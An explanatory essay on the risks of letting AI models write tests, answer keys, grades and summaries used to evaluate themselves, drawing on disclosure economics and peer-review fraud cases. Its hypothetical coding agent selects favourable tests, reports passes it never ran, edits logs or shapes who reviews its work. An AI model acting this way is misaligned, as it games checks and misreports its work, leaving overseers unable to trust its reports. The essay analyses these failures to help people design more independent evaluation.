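# Risks of letting an AI system choose or supply the evidence used to evaluate it

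## What counts as evidence in an evaluation, and who can control it

An evaluation settles a claim about something whose quality nobody can see directly. Schools examine pupils, auditors examine company accounts, and AI developers give new models sets of tasks to find out what the models can do and whether they behave safely. The verdict can be no more reliable than the evidence behind it, and auditors, scientists and courts have long worried about cases where the party under judgment helps to produce that evidence. The same worry now applies to AI models, which write test questions, supply the correct answers, grade responses and summarise results, sometimes for evaluations of themselves. One model has debugged the software its developer used to evaluate it.

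The evaluated party is whoever is being judged, such as the author of a paper, a firm, an AI model, or the company that built the model. A model and its developer control different parts of the evaluation. The developer decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The model produces the responses and, increasingly, the tests and the write-up, and it can get these wrong without anyone at the company knowing.

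### The parts of an evaluation

For example, an engineer at an online shop might need a program that decides whether a customer may return goods. The shop accepts returns "within 30 days". The engineer gives the job to a coding agent, an AI model that can write files and run commands on its own. The agent writes the program and its tests, runs the tests, summarises the result and asks a second model to approve the change. The engineer then puts the program on the shop's website or sends it back to the agent.

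The claim under test is that the program applies the shop's rule. The test items are invented purchases, such as a coat bought on 1 March and returned on 20 March. The answer key holds the correct decision for each purchase. A grader is a person, program or model that scores a response. Here, one grader is the software that compares the program's decisions with the key, and the other is the second model, which judges the change as a whole. The record consists of the log that the software writes and the summary that the agent writes. The engineer is the supervisor, the person who acts on the verdict. Evaluation evidence means everything the verdict is based on, from the test items to the reports the supervisor receives.

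| Part | In the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under test | The program applies the 30-day rule | The engineer words it; the agent interprets it |
| Test items | Invented purchases and returns | The agent |
| Answer key | The correct decision on each return | The agent |
| Grader | Test software, then a second model | The agent starts the software and words the request to the second model; that model's developer shaped what it tends to notice |
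| Record | Log and summary | The software writes the log; the agent writes the summary |
| Supervisor | The engineer | The engineer, working largely from the summary |

The engineer starts the evaluation and makes the final judgment, but the agent controls nearly everything in between. The engineer's final judgment may also be a weaker check than it appears. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But because the favoured option was random, it is hard to attribute the agreement simply to the agent being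 right.

Anthropic's engineers work much as the example describes. Claude, the company's AI model, writes and reviews about 90% of the code for Claude Code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), describes the review process. Claude runs the tests, and a separate agent that starts without the first one's working context reviews the change. More agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. Only findings that pass the vote reach the change's author. A security review and required automated tests can each block the change. A classifier then rates the risk, and whether a human must approve the change depends on that rating, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

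There is some evidence that this works. According to paddo, the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Reversals are a useful check because they reflect problems with code the team had already accepted, rather than a reviewer's opinion beforehand. But someone has to notice a fault before the team can reverse it, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the code.

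A developer can also let an AI system do the work while people control the evidence used to evaluate it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude chooses every step of the method, but people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. The document also describes a group of Claude agents that designed all their own experiments on an open problem in AI safety, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. By contrast, when Anthropic measures the share of Claude Code sessions that succeed, a Claude judge decides what counts as success. By that measure, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rise may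 well be real, but Claude models both did the work and graded it.

### Selection, fabrication and shared error

Control over evidence can distort a verdict in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Selection means choosing which true evidence the evaluator sees. The coding agent might write ten tests for ordinary returns and none for returns near the deadline, where such a program is most likely to fail. Or it might run forty tests, accurately report the thirty-seven that passed, and omit the three that failed.

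Companies can also select evidence, for reasons that have little to do with looking good. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under terms that let the company redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had seen the material and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing. The selection therefore affected METR's readers, who largely have to trust that the evidence supports the conclusions.

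Fabrication means supplying false evidence. For example, an agent reports that all tests passed when it never ran them, or it edits the log. In science, the equivalent is a favourable review from a nonexistent reviewer.

Shared error is a mistake that the evaluated party and its evaluator both make, so neither exposes it. Suppose the shop counts the thirtieth day as inside the limit, but the agent reads "within 30 days" as fewer than 30. The agent writes a program that refuses returns on day 30, then writes a test for that case with "refuse" in the answer key, and the program passes. The second model reads the phrase the same way and approves. The agent has tested the hardest case, run every test and reported honestly, but the shop will still refuse returns it should accept.

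A shared error can occur without any intent to deceive. Nobody in the example hid or invented anything, so neither a more honest agent nor a penalty for dishonesty would have changed the result. The usual checks also fail. Rerunning the tests exposes fabricated results but not selected ones, because the reported tests really do pass. To catch selection, the engineer has to ask what else the agent ran or could have run. With a shared error, even a complete and truthful answer to that question does not help. The engineer needs an answer key from another source, such as the shop's written policy or the person who drafted it.

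How much a review helps depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent misreads one instruction in ten, and a reviewer catches every misreading it does not share. If the reviewer has an independent one-in-ten chance of the same misreading, one change in a hundred passes review with the fault. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent and misreads the same instructions, it catches none of the faults, and one change in ten passes with one. Real pairs of models presumably fall between these cases.

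The blogger paddo reports that, in his own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. This fits the idea that different models notice different things, but it is one person's count, and any second review tends to find something new. To isolate shared error, one would have to send the same 51 changes back to Claude and compare how many serious bugs the two reviews found.

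An evaluator is independent when the party being evaluated does not choose, pay, inform or resemble it in ways that shift the verdict. Independence prevents these distortions, or at least keeps them small. Discussions of conflicts of interest usually focus on choosing and paying, but resemblance becomes more important when the evaluator may be a copy of the system it evaluates.

### Why developers let models supply evidence

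All this would be a minor issue if people still did most of the work of building AI, but at Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed figures, they no longer write most of the code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The company's amended share-offering filing gave a figure above 90% for September, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The two numbers may not measure the same thing (the first is a deliberately conservative count of lines), so the gap between them is a poor guide to the trend.

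In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from almost nothing in February (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Associated Press). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved Claude in a weaker sense, with Claude doing large pieces under close human direction. Some 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company arrived at it using ratings from its own models, so the estimate of how much Claude does depends partly on evidence that Claude supplied.

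In an outside assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR based the assessment on internal data that Anthropic provided and interviews with Anthropic staff.

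None of these figures gives the share of evaluation work that models do, but they do explain the pressure to hand it over. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and 金融界 gives a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. But more code still means more review, since someone or something has to read every line. The company reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team therefore looks for the least human review time that does not increase reversals or incidents.

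Cost has the same effect. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between a weak baseline and the best achievable result on the AI safety problem mentioned above. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using around $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but at that price a developer can run far more experiments than its staff can read, and someone has to decide which results to believe.

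There are also tasks that few people can check. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. It put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Writing harder tasks and reliable answer keys takes experts, who are scarce and expensive, so a model is often the cheapest available source of both.

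Model-supplied evidence can also be good. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. This kind of retrospective doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, but a developer who refused all such help would be giving up real safety. It is hard to know when to trust such evidence. Brodsky, in *Who watches the AI watchers?*, quotes the IBM researcher Kush Varshney, who calls this problem "validating validators" and regards it as open.

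### Peer review as a comparison

Scientific peer review has used a version of this arrangement for decades. A researcher sends a paper to a journal, where an editor, often an active scientist in a neighbouring field, decides whether it deserves a closer look. If so, the editor asks a few other researchers to review it. They are usually unpaid, and in many fields the author never learns their names. Each reviewer writes a report on the paper's methods and conclusions and recommends that the journal accept it, ask for changes or reject it, but the editor makes the decision.

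In the terms used above, the author is the evaluated party, the reviewers are graders and the editor is the supervisor. There is no answer key, because the paper is supposed to contain something nobody knew before. The author also writes most of the record, since reviewers seldom repeat the experiment and normally judge it from the author's description.

Many journals invite authors to propose reviewers. The editor may use or ignore these author-suggested reviewers. Journals ask for suggestions for reasons similar to those AI developers have for letting a system choose or supply evidence about itself. Editors handle papers outside their own specialty, many researchers decline to review, and the author often knows better than anyone who could follow the work. Some authors abused the invitation by making up reviewers and writing the reports themselves.

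A journal can also delegate the editor's role to a guest editor, an outside researcher who runs a special issue (a collection of papers on one theme) and chooses its reviewers. Anyone who captures that position controls both the reviews and their oversight. If a journal later concludes that it cannot stand behind a paper, it may issue a retraction, a formal, public withdrawal that usually comes with a notice giving the reason.

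Peer review is a useful comparison largely because retractions leave a public record of its failures, which is something AI evaluation mostly lacks. Researchers have also compared the verdicts of author-suggested reviewers with those of reviewers found by editors, and several journals have changed their rules, which allows before-and-after comparisons.

Peer review and AI evaluation are similar in structure, but the comparison could fail in several ways. A human reviewer, unlike a model, has a reputation and a career to lose. Two reviewers from the same field may share blind spots, but two instances of a model are copies of each other. An author who invents a reviewer does so deliberately, whereas a model can produce misleading evidence without anything that deserves to be called a motive. A developer can also repeat an AI evaluation thousands of times with one element changed, which no journal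 can do with a paper. Peer review is therefore likely to be a better guide to the selection and fabrication of evidence than to shared error, and only experiments on the models themselves can show how far the comparison holds.

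## What theory says about evidence selected by the evaluated party

Simple arithmetic shows how much selection, shared error and a lenient grader can each inflate a verdict. It is harder to work out how an evaluator should respond. Economists have studied that problem for more than forty years, and their answers depend heavily on what the evaluator knows about the evidence it has not seen.

### How large the distortions can be

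Suppose a developer tests a model with a true accuracy of 70% on ten sets of 100 questions and reports only the best score. Luck in the choice of questions gives each score a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 4.6 percentage points. On average, the best of these ten scores is about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the developer reports about 77%.

The figure of 1.54 assumes that the tests are independent and that chance deviations follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of two results is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, and the best of 100 by 2.51. The effect can be more serious when the evaluator sets a pass mark. If the mark is two standard errors above 70%, this model passes a single test about 2% of the time, but its best result from ten tests passes about 21% of the time. Longer tests reduce the inflation. With 10,000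 questions in each set, the best of ten results is too high by 0.7 points on average.

Adding more questions does not reduce errors that the model shares with the answer key. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same wrong answers to the other 20 every time. If the model also writes the answer key, it scores 100%, whereas a correct key would give it 80%. The gap stays at 20 points however many similar questions the developer adds, because the errors are not random.

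Such a key can also reverse a ranking. A second model that is right on the same 80 questions and on ten others is better, but it scores at most 90% against the first model's key, which marks those ten extra correct answers wrong, while the first model scores 100%. An equally flawed key from an unrelated model would understate the first model's score. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the first model would score between 64% and 68% instead of 80%, depending on how often both give the same wrong answer. Researchers have since measured how much real models gain from writing their own keys.

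A pass from a lenient grader is weak evidence of good work, even if the grader doesn't share the mistakes of the system it grades. Suppose a grader receives 100 good pieces of work and 100 bad ones, and passes 99% of the good and 95% of the bad. Of the 194 pieces that pass, 99 are good, so a pass raises the probability that a piece is good from 50% to only 51%. If the grader instead passed 90% of the good and 30% of the bad, a pass would raise that probability to 75%, even though the grader would wrongly reject ten good pieces.

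The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio of the grader's pass rate for good work to its pass rate for bad work, which is 1.04 for the lenient grader and 3 for the stricter one. It would take passes from 27 lenient graders, all making independent mistakes, to provide as much evidence as one pass from the stricter grader. Extra copies of the same lenient grader would add nothing, because they would make the same mistakes. Knowing that a grader passes 99% of good work is therefore almost useless without knowing how much bad work it passes.

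### How a sceptical evaluator can force disclosure

An evaluator who expects selection need not take the reported evidence at face value, and under some conditions can make selection pointless. The standard argument comes from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981). *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data.

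In Grossman's example, a seller offers a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may say nothing or make a vague claim such as "at least six", but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee.

Suppose buyers assume at first that an unlabelled box holds 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by labelling the box. Buyers realise that the remaining unlabelled boxes hold 50 or fewer and lower their estimate to about 25, so every seller with more than 25 now gains by labelling too. This continues until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label. Vague labels fail for the same reason. Buyers take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have said seven.

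The seller therefore discloses the true number without any law requiring it. This holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyers again, the case where one would most expect concealment.

Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can conceal any data but cannot misreport it, and he earns more when the buyer thinks better of the product. He can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. A buyer who understands how the salesman behaves also cannot overestimate the product on average. An estimate that is never too low and not too high on average must be right every time, so the salesman cannot gain by hiding anything relevant.

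A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer. If the regulator knows that the developer ran ten safety tests but receives only eight results, it should assume that the missing two are as bad as possible. The developer then does better by releasing any result that is better than the worst possible one.

### What changes when the evaluator does not know what exists

The argument depends on the regulator knowing about the ten tests. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He mentions but does not analyse the case where the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has.

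A small example shows how quickly the pressure to disclose weakens when the regulator doesn't know whether a developer has evidence. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe in some respect, and one test would show which. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. A developer publishes a good result, but says nothing if the result is bad or if it never ran the test. Out of 100 such developers, 25 publish a good result, 25 hide a bad one and 50 have nothing to report. Of the 75 silent developers, 25 have safe models, so the regulator should put the probability that a silent developer's model is safe at one in three. That is far too high for the 25 developers hiding a bad result, since all their models are unsafe.

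If the regulator is 90% sure that the developer ran the test, silence lowers the probability that the system is safe to 9%. If the regulator is only 10% sure, the probability stays at 47%, barely below the starting point, so the developer loses almost nothing by hiding a bad result. AI testing can easily resemble the second case, because an agent can run a test forty times in an afternoon and leave no trace that outsiders can see. A log of every run that the evaluated party cannot edit would restore much of the evaluator's ability to draw conclusions from silence.

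The argument also assumes that the evaluated party cannot lie, so it fails if that party fabricates evidence. It further assumes that the evaluator can understand what it receives. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could explain a contribution to ulcer research only by taking the patient through years of medical training. Someone who receives the full transcripts of thousands of AI agents is in a similar position to the patient.

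The evaluated party must also have no legitimate reason to withhold evidence. Anthropic cited confidentiality when it withheld much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Assuming the worst about every missing item would probably have been unfair to Anthropic, but if readers accept confidentiality as an excuse, other companies can use it to hide bad results. Disclosure also covers only what the evaluated party knows, so it cannot expose a shared error.

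An evaluator who does not know what evidence exists can try to find a party who wants to reveal it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a sophisticated evaluator who is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition between interested parties. For an evaluator who lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, although the conventional view is that it brings out all the relevant facts. Two parties may both want to withhold the same fact, as a developer and a supplier might if both want a product to launch on time.

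Competition between parties supplying evidence works best when their interests are sufficiently opposed. A fact that hurts one side then helps the other, so one of them has a reason to produce it, and the evaluator needs less prior knowledge and less strategic skill. Both sides still need access to the facts, and the evaluator must be able to verify what they produce. A second AI model asked to criticise the first would meet these conditions only if its training rewarded it for exposing faults, it had the full record, and it could detect the faults, which a copy of the first model may not be able to do. Debate experiments test a version of this competition by having models argue opposite sides before a judge.

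### When selected evidence helps the evaluator

Even a fully open developer may hold more evidence than an evaluator can read. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, show that such hand-picked evidence can be worth more than the same amount of random evidence. One of their examples is the *agrégation*, the French examination for teaching posts, in which candidates draw two subjects at random and, as the examiner knows, choose the one they can handle better.

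The best of ten results is too high on average, but an evaluator who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract the expected inflation. The remaining error depends on how much the best result varies by chance. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of ten varies less than a single random result, because very high results are rare. With other kinds of noise, selection can make no difference or do harm. The table gives the arithmetic for ten results, in units of the standard deviation of a single result.

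| Type of noise | Average inflation of the best of ten | Standard deviation of the best of ten | Effect on an evaluator who expects selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 1.54 | 0.59 | Helps |
| Gumbel (skewed, with a longer upper tail) | 1.80 | 1.00 | None |
| Exponential (more strongly skewed) | 1.93 | 1.24 | Harms |

Selection helps when extreme high results are rarer than under Gumbel noise, and harms when they are more common. Under Gumbel noise itself, selection raises all results by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. An AI model's average score on many independent questions has roughly normal noise, which produces fewer extreme high results than Gumbel noise, so selection may help fairly often in AI testing.

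Full disclosure would still be better if reading took no time, because the average of all ten normal results has a standard deviation of only 0.32. But reading does take time, and Di Tillio and colleagues show that an evaluator can sometimes gain by agreeing in advance to look at a single result that the evaluated party selects. If running tests is cheap enough and the noise is normal, this gives the evaluator a higher payoff, after costs, than a random sample of any size. It can even beat full disclosure. The limit on reading gives the evaluated party a reason to run many tests, so the evaluator benefits from those tests without reading them all. The evaluated party cannot fool the evaluator by running more tests, because the evaluator expects that and adjusts for it.

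The evaluator in this model does not see the number of runs, but can work it out from what runs cost and what the evaluated party stands to gain. This is hard to do in practice. An evaluator who mistakes the best of 100 results for an ordinary one overestimates by 2.5 standard errors. Companies with more computing power can also do more runs, so the same reported score may need different corrections for different developers. The 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* states its main result specifically for anticipated selection and treats unanticipated selection as a separate case.

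With normally distributed noise, the evaluator benefits from seeing the best result but loses from seeing only results above a fixed cut-off. A developer's best run can therefore be better evidence than an arbitrary run above the pass mark, even though reporting either may appear equally selective.

### Hiding the test from the developer

An evaluator can also withhold some information. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a Stanford and Harvard paper for the NeurIPS 2026 machine-learning conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a game between an evaluator and an AI developer. The evaluator wants AI models to perform well on every task that matters to society but can test only some of those tasks. The developer may know of others, since large AI companies build their own private tests. The evaluator announces how it will select and score tasks, the developer trains a model, and then the evaluator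 tests it.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed list covering only part of the range of tasks cannot guarantee the best outcome for society. This holds even if the developer never sees the individual questions, because knowing the type of task is enough for it to narrow its training.

When the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and draws one at random after training, the developer's best strategy is to perform well on average across all the tasks it thinks might come up, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator can test only five, a developer that thinks all ten are equally likely to be tested will train for all ten, including the five the evaluator can't test. The evaluator benefits because the developer overestimates how many tasks the evaluator can test.

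Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of the tasks, where *B* is the largest difference in performance between any two models on one task. Beliefs and importance are both expressed as weights on the tasks, and the distance runs from 0, when the weights agree, to 1, when they have no tasks in common. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, the guarantee gives no extra information once the distance reaches a quarter. A developer that correctly guessed which five of the ten tasks the evaluator held, for example, would be at a distance of one half.

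The scheme also makes scores noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, a published score based on one random task has the same standard deviation. Averaging the scores on *k* random tasks divides the standard deviation by about √*k*, as long as the pool is much larger than *k*, so 25 tasks reduce it to about 4 points. But every task the evaluator reveals helps the developer guess what the pool contains. At 25 tasks a round, the developer sees 50 tasks after two rounds, instead of after 50 rounds at one task each.

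Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind does not solve this, because the developer gradually learns which kinds come up. The evaluator has to keep shifting its mix of tasks towards what matters, for example by using reports of failures in everyday use. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with a pool of 400 tasks, built from 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The pool covered eight skills, but the evaluator initially knew only tasks that involved four of them. When the evaluator did not correct its mix, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. With regular corrections, the loss rose and then fell. The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the simulation cannot show how a real company would respond.

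Finding new tasks may also be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public leaderboard for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year. They also acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to audit. The developer must also be unable to see the pool, so secrecy helps little if the developer's own model wrote the test items or debugged the software that runs them.

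### Reviewers who read the same AI assessment

Another safeguard, used in peer review, is to ask more than one person. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers who each estimate a paper's quality with some error, and an editor who averages their estimates. If the errors are independent, the average of two equally accurate reviewers has half the error variance of one reviewer's estimate. But reviewers who read the same AI report may repeat its errors.

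If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers reduce the variance by only a quarter, and adding more can't reduce it by more than half. The AI report may still be worth having if it makes each reviewer more accurate. At that correlation, the report has to reduce each reviewer's error variance by a third for the pair to do as well as two reviewers without it.

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), also models what reviewers choose to investigate. Two reviewers who see the same AI assessment can copy its mistakes, look into related parts of the manuscript and miss the same problems. The editor then receives two reports that contain less information than they seem to. Giving the assessment to only one reviewer can work better, because the journal benefits from the AI and keeps one independent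 investigation. Holding the assessment back until both reviews are in does not fully solve the problem, because reviewers who know in advance which issues the AI will check may change what they examine themselves.

A journal may not be able to keep AI out of peer review. In the blog post *what to do about ai referee reports*, Gans describes receiving five reviews of one of his papers and suspecting that AI had written the most positive one. Detection software flagged that review, a second review, and part of a third. This is a single case, and such software can be wrong, but it shows how an editor might count reviews from similar tools as separate opinions.

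Bhargava and colleagues propose addressing this problem by having each journal supply its own AI reviewer, let authors respond to its report, and measure how much it makes the human reviewers' errors correlated. In Gans's model, an official assessment can also help if it replaces some private use of tools that make similar errors, though giving it to one reviewer may still be better than giving it to both.

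Gans also suggests a way to compare these policies without knowing how good the papers are. A journal can randomly give the assessment to neither, one or both reviewers, and then compare how much the reviewers disagree. In the simple averaging model, disagreement between two unaided reviewers shows how noisy they are, and pairing an aided reviewer with an unaided one then shows how noisy the aided reviewer is. If two aided reviewers disagree less than expected from their individual noise, their errors are correlated. The comparison would still miss any mistake that all reviewers make with or without the AI, because shared mistakes like this don't cause disagreement.

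## Case reports and retraction counts on fake reviewers and compromised editors

Gans, and Bhargava and colleagues, worry about real reviewers who make the same mistakes. Since about 2012, journals have also had to handle reviewers who did not exist and editors with undisclosed ties to authors. Each scheme exploited a particular weakness in how journals choose reviewers, and something other than the content of the reviews usually exposed it.

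### Invented reviewers

Claudiu Supuran, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Enzyme Inhibition and Medicinal Chemistry*, became suspicious of the reviews for papers by Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea. The reviews often arrived within 24 hours, although editors usually struggle to find willing reviewers. Their content looked normal, as they were mostly favourable and suggested some improvements. When Supuran confronted Moon in 2012, Moon admitted that he had written many of them himself.

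Informa Healthcare, the journal's publisher, invited authors to suggest reviewers. Moon gave the names of real scientists or made names up, often with email addresses that went to him or his colleagues. Informa journals retracted 28 of his papers, according to Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*. His total across all publishers later reached 35, according to *Retraction count grows to 35 for scientist who faked emails*, from Retraction Watch, a news site that keeps a large database of retractions. Moon took the blame, but he said that "of course authors will ask for their friends" and thought editors should have been checking.

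ScholarOne, a system that several large publishers used, emailed login details to whatever address the journal had for a reviewer. Whoever opened the message could sign in as the reviewer without further proof of identity.

A much larger scheme at the *Journal of Vibration and Control* exploited the same gap. In May 2013 an author told the editor-in-chief, Ali Nayfeh, that he had received emails about his paper from two people claiming to be reviewers. Reviewers do not normally contact authors, and these two were using Gmail accounts. The publisher, SAGE, wrote to the scientists whose names they had used, at their university addresses. One replied that he had not sent the email and did not work in the field.

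About 20 SAGE employees investigated for 14 months. They compared the wording of reviews, the reference lists and the time each review took, sometimes only a few minutes, and found 130 suspicious accounts. They also noticed that some authors reviewed and cited one another unusually often. SAGE retracted 60 papers in July 2014. Peter Chen, an engineer in Taiwan, co-authored nearly all of them and later took sole responsibility, according to Taiwan's state news agency. For most of the 60, the journal had used only reviewers the authors had nominated, so no independent person had judged the work.

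BioMed Central found a different pattern, in which authors with no apparent connection to one another suggested similar reviewers. This pointed to a third party. The publisher had put 50 manuscripts on hold when it described the problem in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, and in 2015 it retracted 43 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *BioMed Central retracting 43 papers for fake peer review*, some of the manipulation seemed to come from agencies that sold authors language editing and help with submissions. BioMed Central could not establish whether the authors knew that the agencies were inventing reviewers. A company that didn't know its AI model had fabricated test results would be in much the same position as an author who didn't know about the fake reviewers.

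In 2017 Springer retracted 107 papers that *Tumor Biology* had published between 2012 and 2016. The authors had suggested real experts as reviewers but supplied false email addresses, and accomplices at those addresses sent in glowing reviews. According to Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, the editors discovered this while reviewing their procedures, when they contacted the experts and learned that the experts had never seen the papers. The editors could have checked at any time in those years, as easily as Grossman's buyers could count their apples, but authors had little reason to expect them to.

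Impersonating reviewers still gets papers published. Elsevier has retracted some 50 papers by one Brazilian biologist after finding reviews signed with real scientists' names without their consent, according to a press report quoted in For Better Science's *Schneider Shorts* (2025).

Speed and repeated wording would be poor signs of a fake AI review, because genuine AI reviews also arrive in seconds and often resemble one another. Checking with the supposed reviewer carries over better to AI graders, since an engineer can look in a tamper-proof log to see whether the coding agent ever called the second model.

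### Obtaining the editor's role

An author who invents reviewers has to do so for every paper and still needs an editor to pick them. Someone who controls the editor's role has neither problem. In 2012 an unknown person got into an editor's account at Elsevier's *Optics & Laser Technology* and assigned papers to fake reviewers. Elsevier retracted 11 papers but did not implicate their authors and let them resubmit their work.

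A decade later, manipulating peer review at *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that covers most of science, did not require breaking into an account. Its academic editors are outside researchers who manage peer review with as much or as little staff help as they want, and authors can request a particular editor. In March 2022 an editor noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 agriculture manuscripts in ten months. The journal's ethics team started with 50 suspect papers and within a month had a list of more than 300 submissions, about 100 of which were already published.

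Authors had requested the same academic editor for a quarter of those submissions, and that editor handled more than 30, according to Retraction Watch's *PLOS ONE to retract more than 100 papers for manipulated peer review* (2022). The team found editors who had not disclosed that they had recently published with the authors or worked at the same institution. These editors had then invited reviewers who also had undisclosed ties to the authors. Asking the reviewers whether they had written the reviews, as *Tumor Biology* did, would probably have revealed nothing, because the problem was their relationship to the authors.

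Renee Hoch, who managed the ethics team, said one or two of the articles might not look especially serious, but a group of 100 or 300 did. About 1,700 authors were involved in the submissions, three quarters of them in only one. A core of 41 authors and editors were involved in ten or more.

Three authors who answered Retraction Watch's questions disputed the retractions. One said that his team had proposed two other editors and that the journal had picked the one who handled the paper. If he is right, a rule against authors requesting particular editors would not have prevented every case.

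A single editor can affect far more papers than a fake reviewer account can. SAGE found 130 suspicious accounts behind 60 papers. One *PLOS ONE* editor handled 79 papers between 2019 and 2023, and the journal later retracted 52 of them. That count comes from a *Nature* investigation, as summarised in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system*. The editor told *Nature* that he had based his decisions on the reviewers' reports and lacked the tools to detect conflicts of interest.

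A coding agent that arranges its own review has some of the same power. If it can influence who reviews its work and what they see, it doesn't need to fake a review.

### Special issues at Hindawi and Elsevier

Special issues let an outsider openly act as editor. Journals often approach guest editors, but a researcher can also propose an issue to a journal, according to Social Science Space, a website about social research. Guest editors are typically unpaid, while the publisher may charge authors a fee for each paper. A publisher can therefore earn more by running more special issues, even if it has trouble supervising them.

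Hindawi, an open-access publisher, relied heavily on special issues. In April 2022, one of its chief editors raised concerns about papers in a single special issue. Staff checked the rest of that journal and then Hindawi's other journals, using new software that showed all reviewer activity together. They found duplicated text in reviews, a few people who had done a great many reviews, reviews returned extremely quickly, and misuse of the databases publishers use to vet reviewers. Hindawi suspected rings of colluding reviewers and editors, and in September 2022 it announced 511 retractions in 16 journals, as Retraction Watch reported.

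Wiley, which had bought Hindawi in January 2021, eventually retracted more than 11,300 papers and closed 19 of the journals, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The final number of retractions was about 22 times the earlier count.

Outsiders had noticed problems earlier. *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, by the blogger jamesclaims, reports that before August 2022 readers had left more than 2,000 comments about Hindawi papers on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research. Some warning signs were visible on the papers themselves. In one special issue of 62 papers, the submission dates showed that authors sent in a revised version about 20 days after the first, on average, which is hardly enough time to find reviewers, let alone for them to read the papers. Of the 62 contact authors, 51 gave email addresses from a university where they did not work, and many of the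 addresses were almost consecutive.

The clean-up also missed papers. Two years later, jamesclaims still found nonsense in Hindawi's archive, including a breast cancer paper that distinguishes two kinds of calcification but calls both microcalcification.

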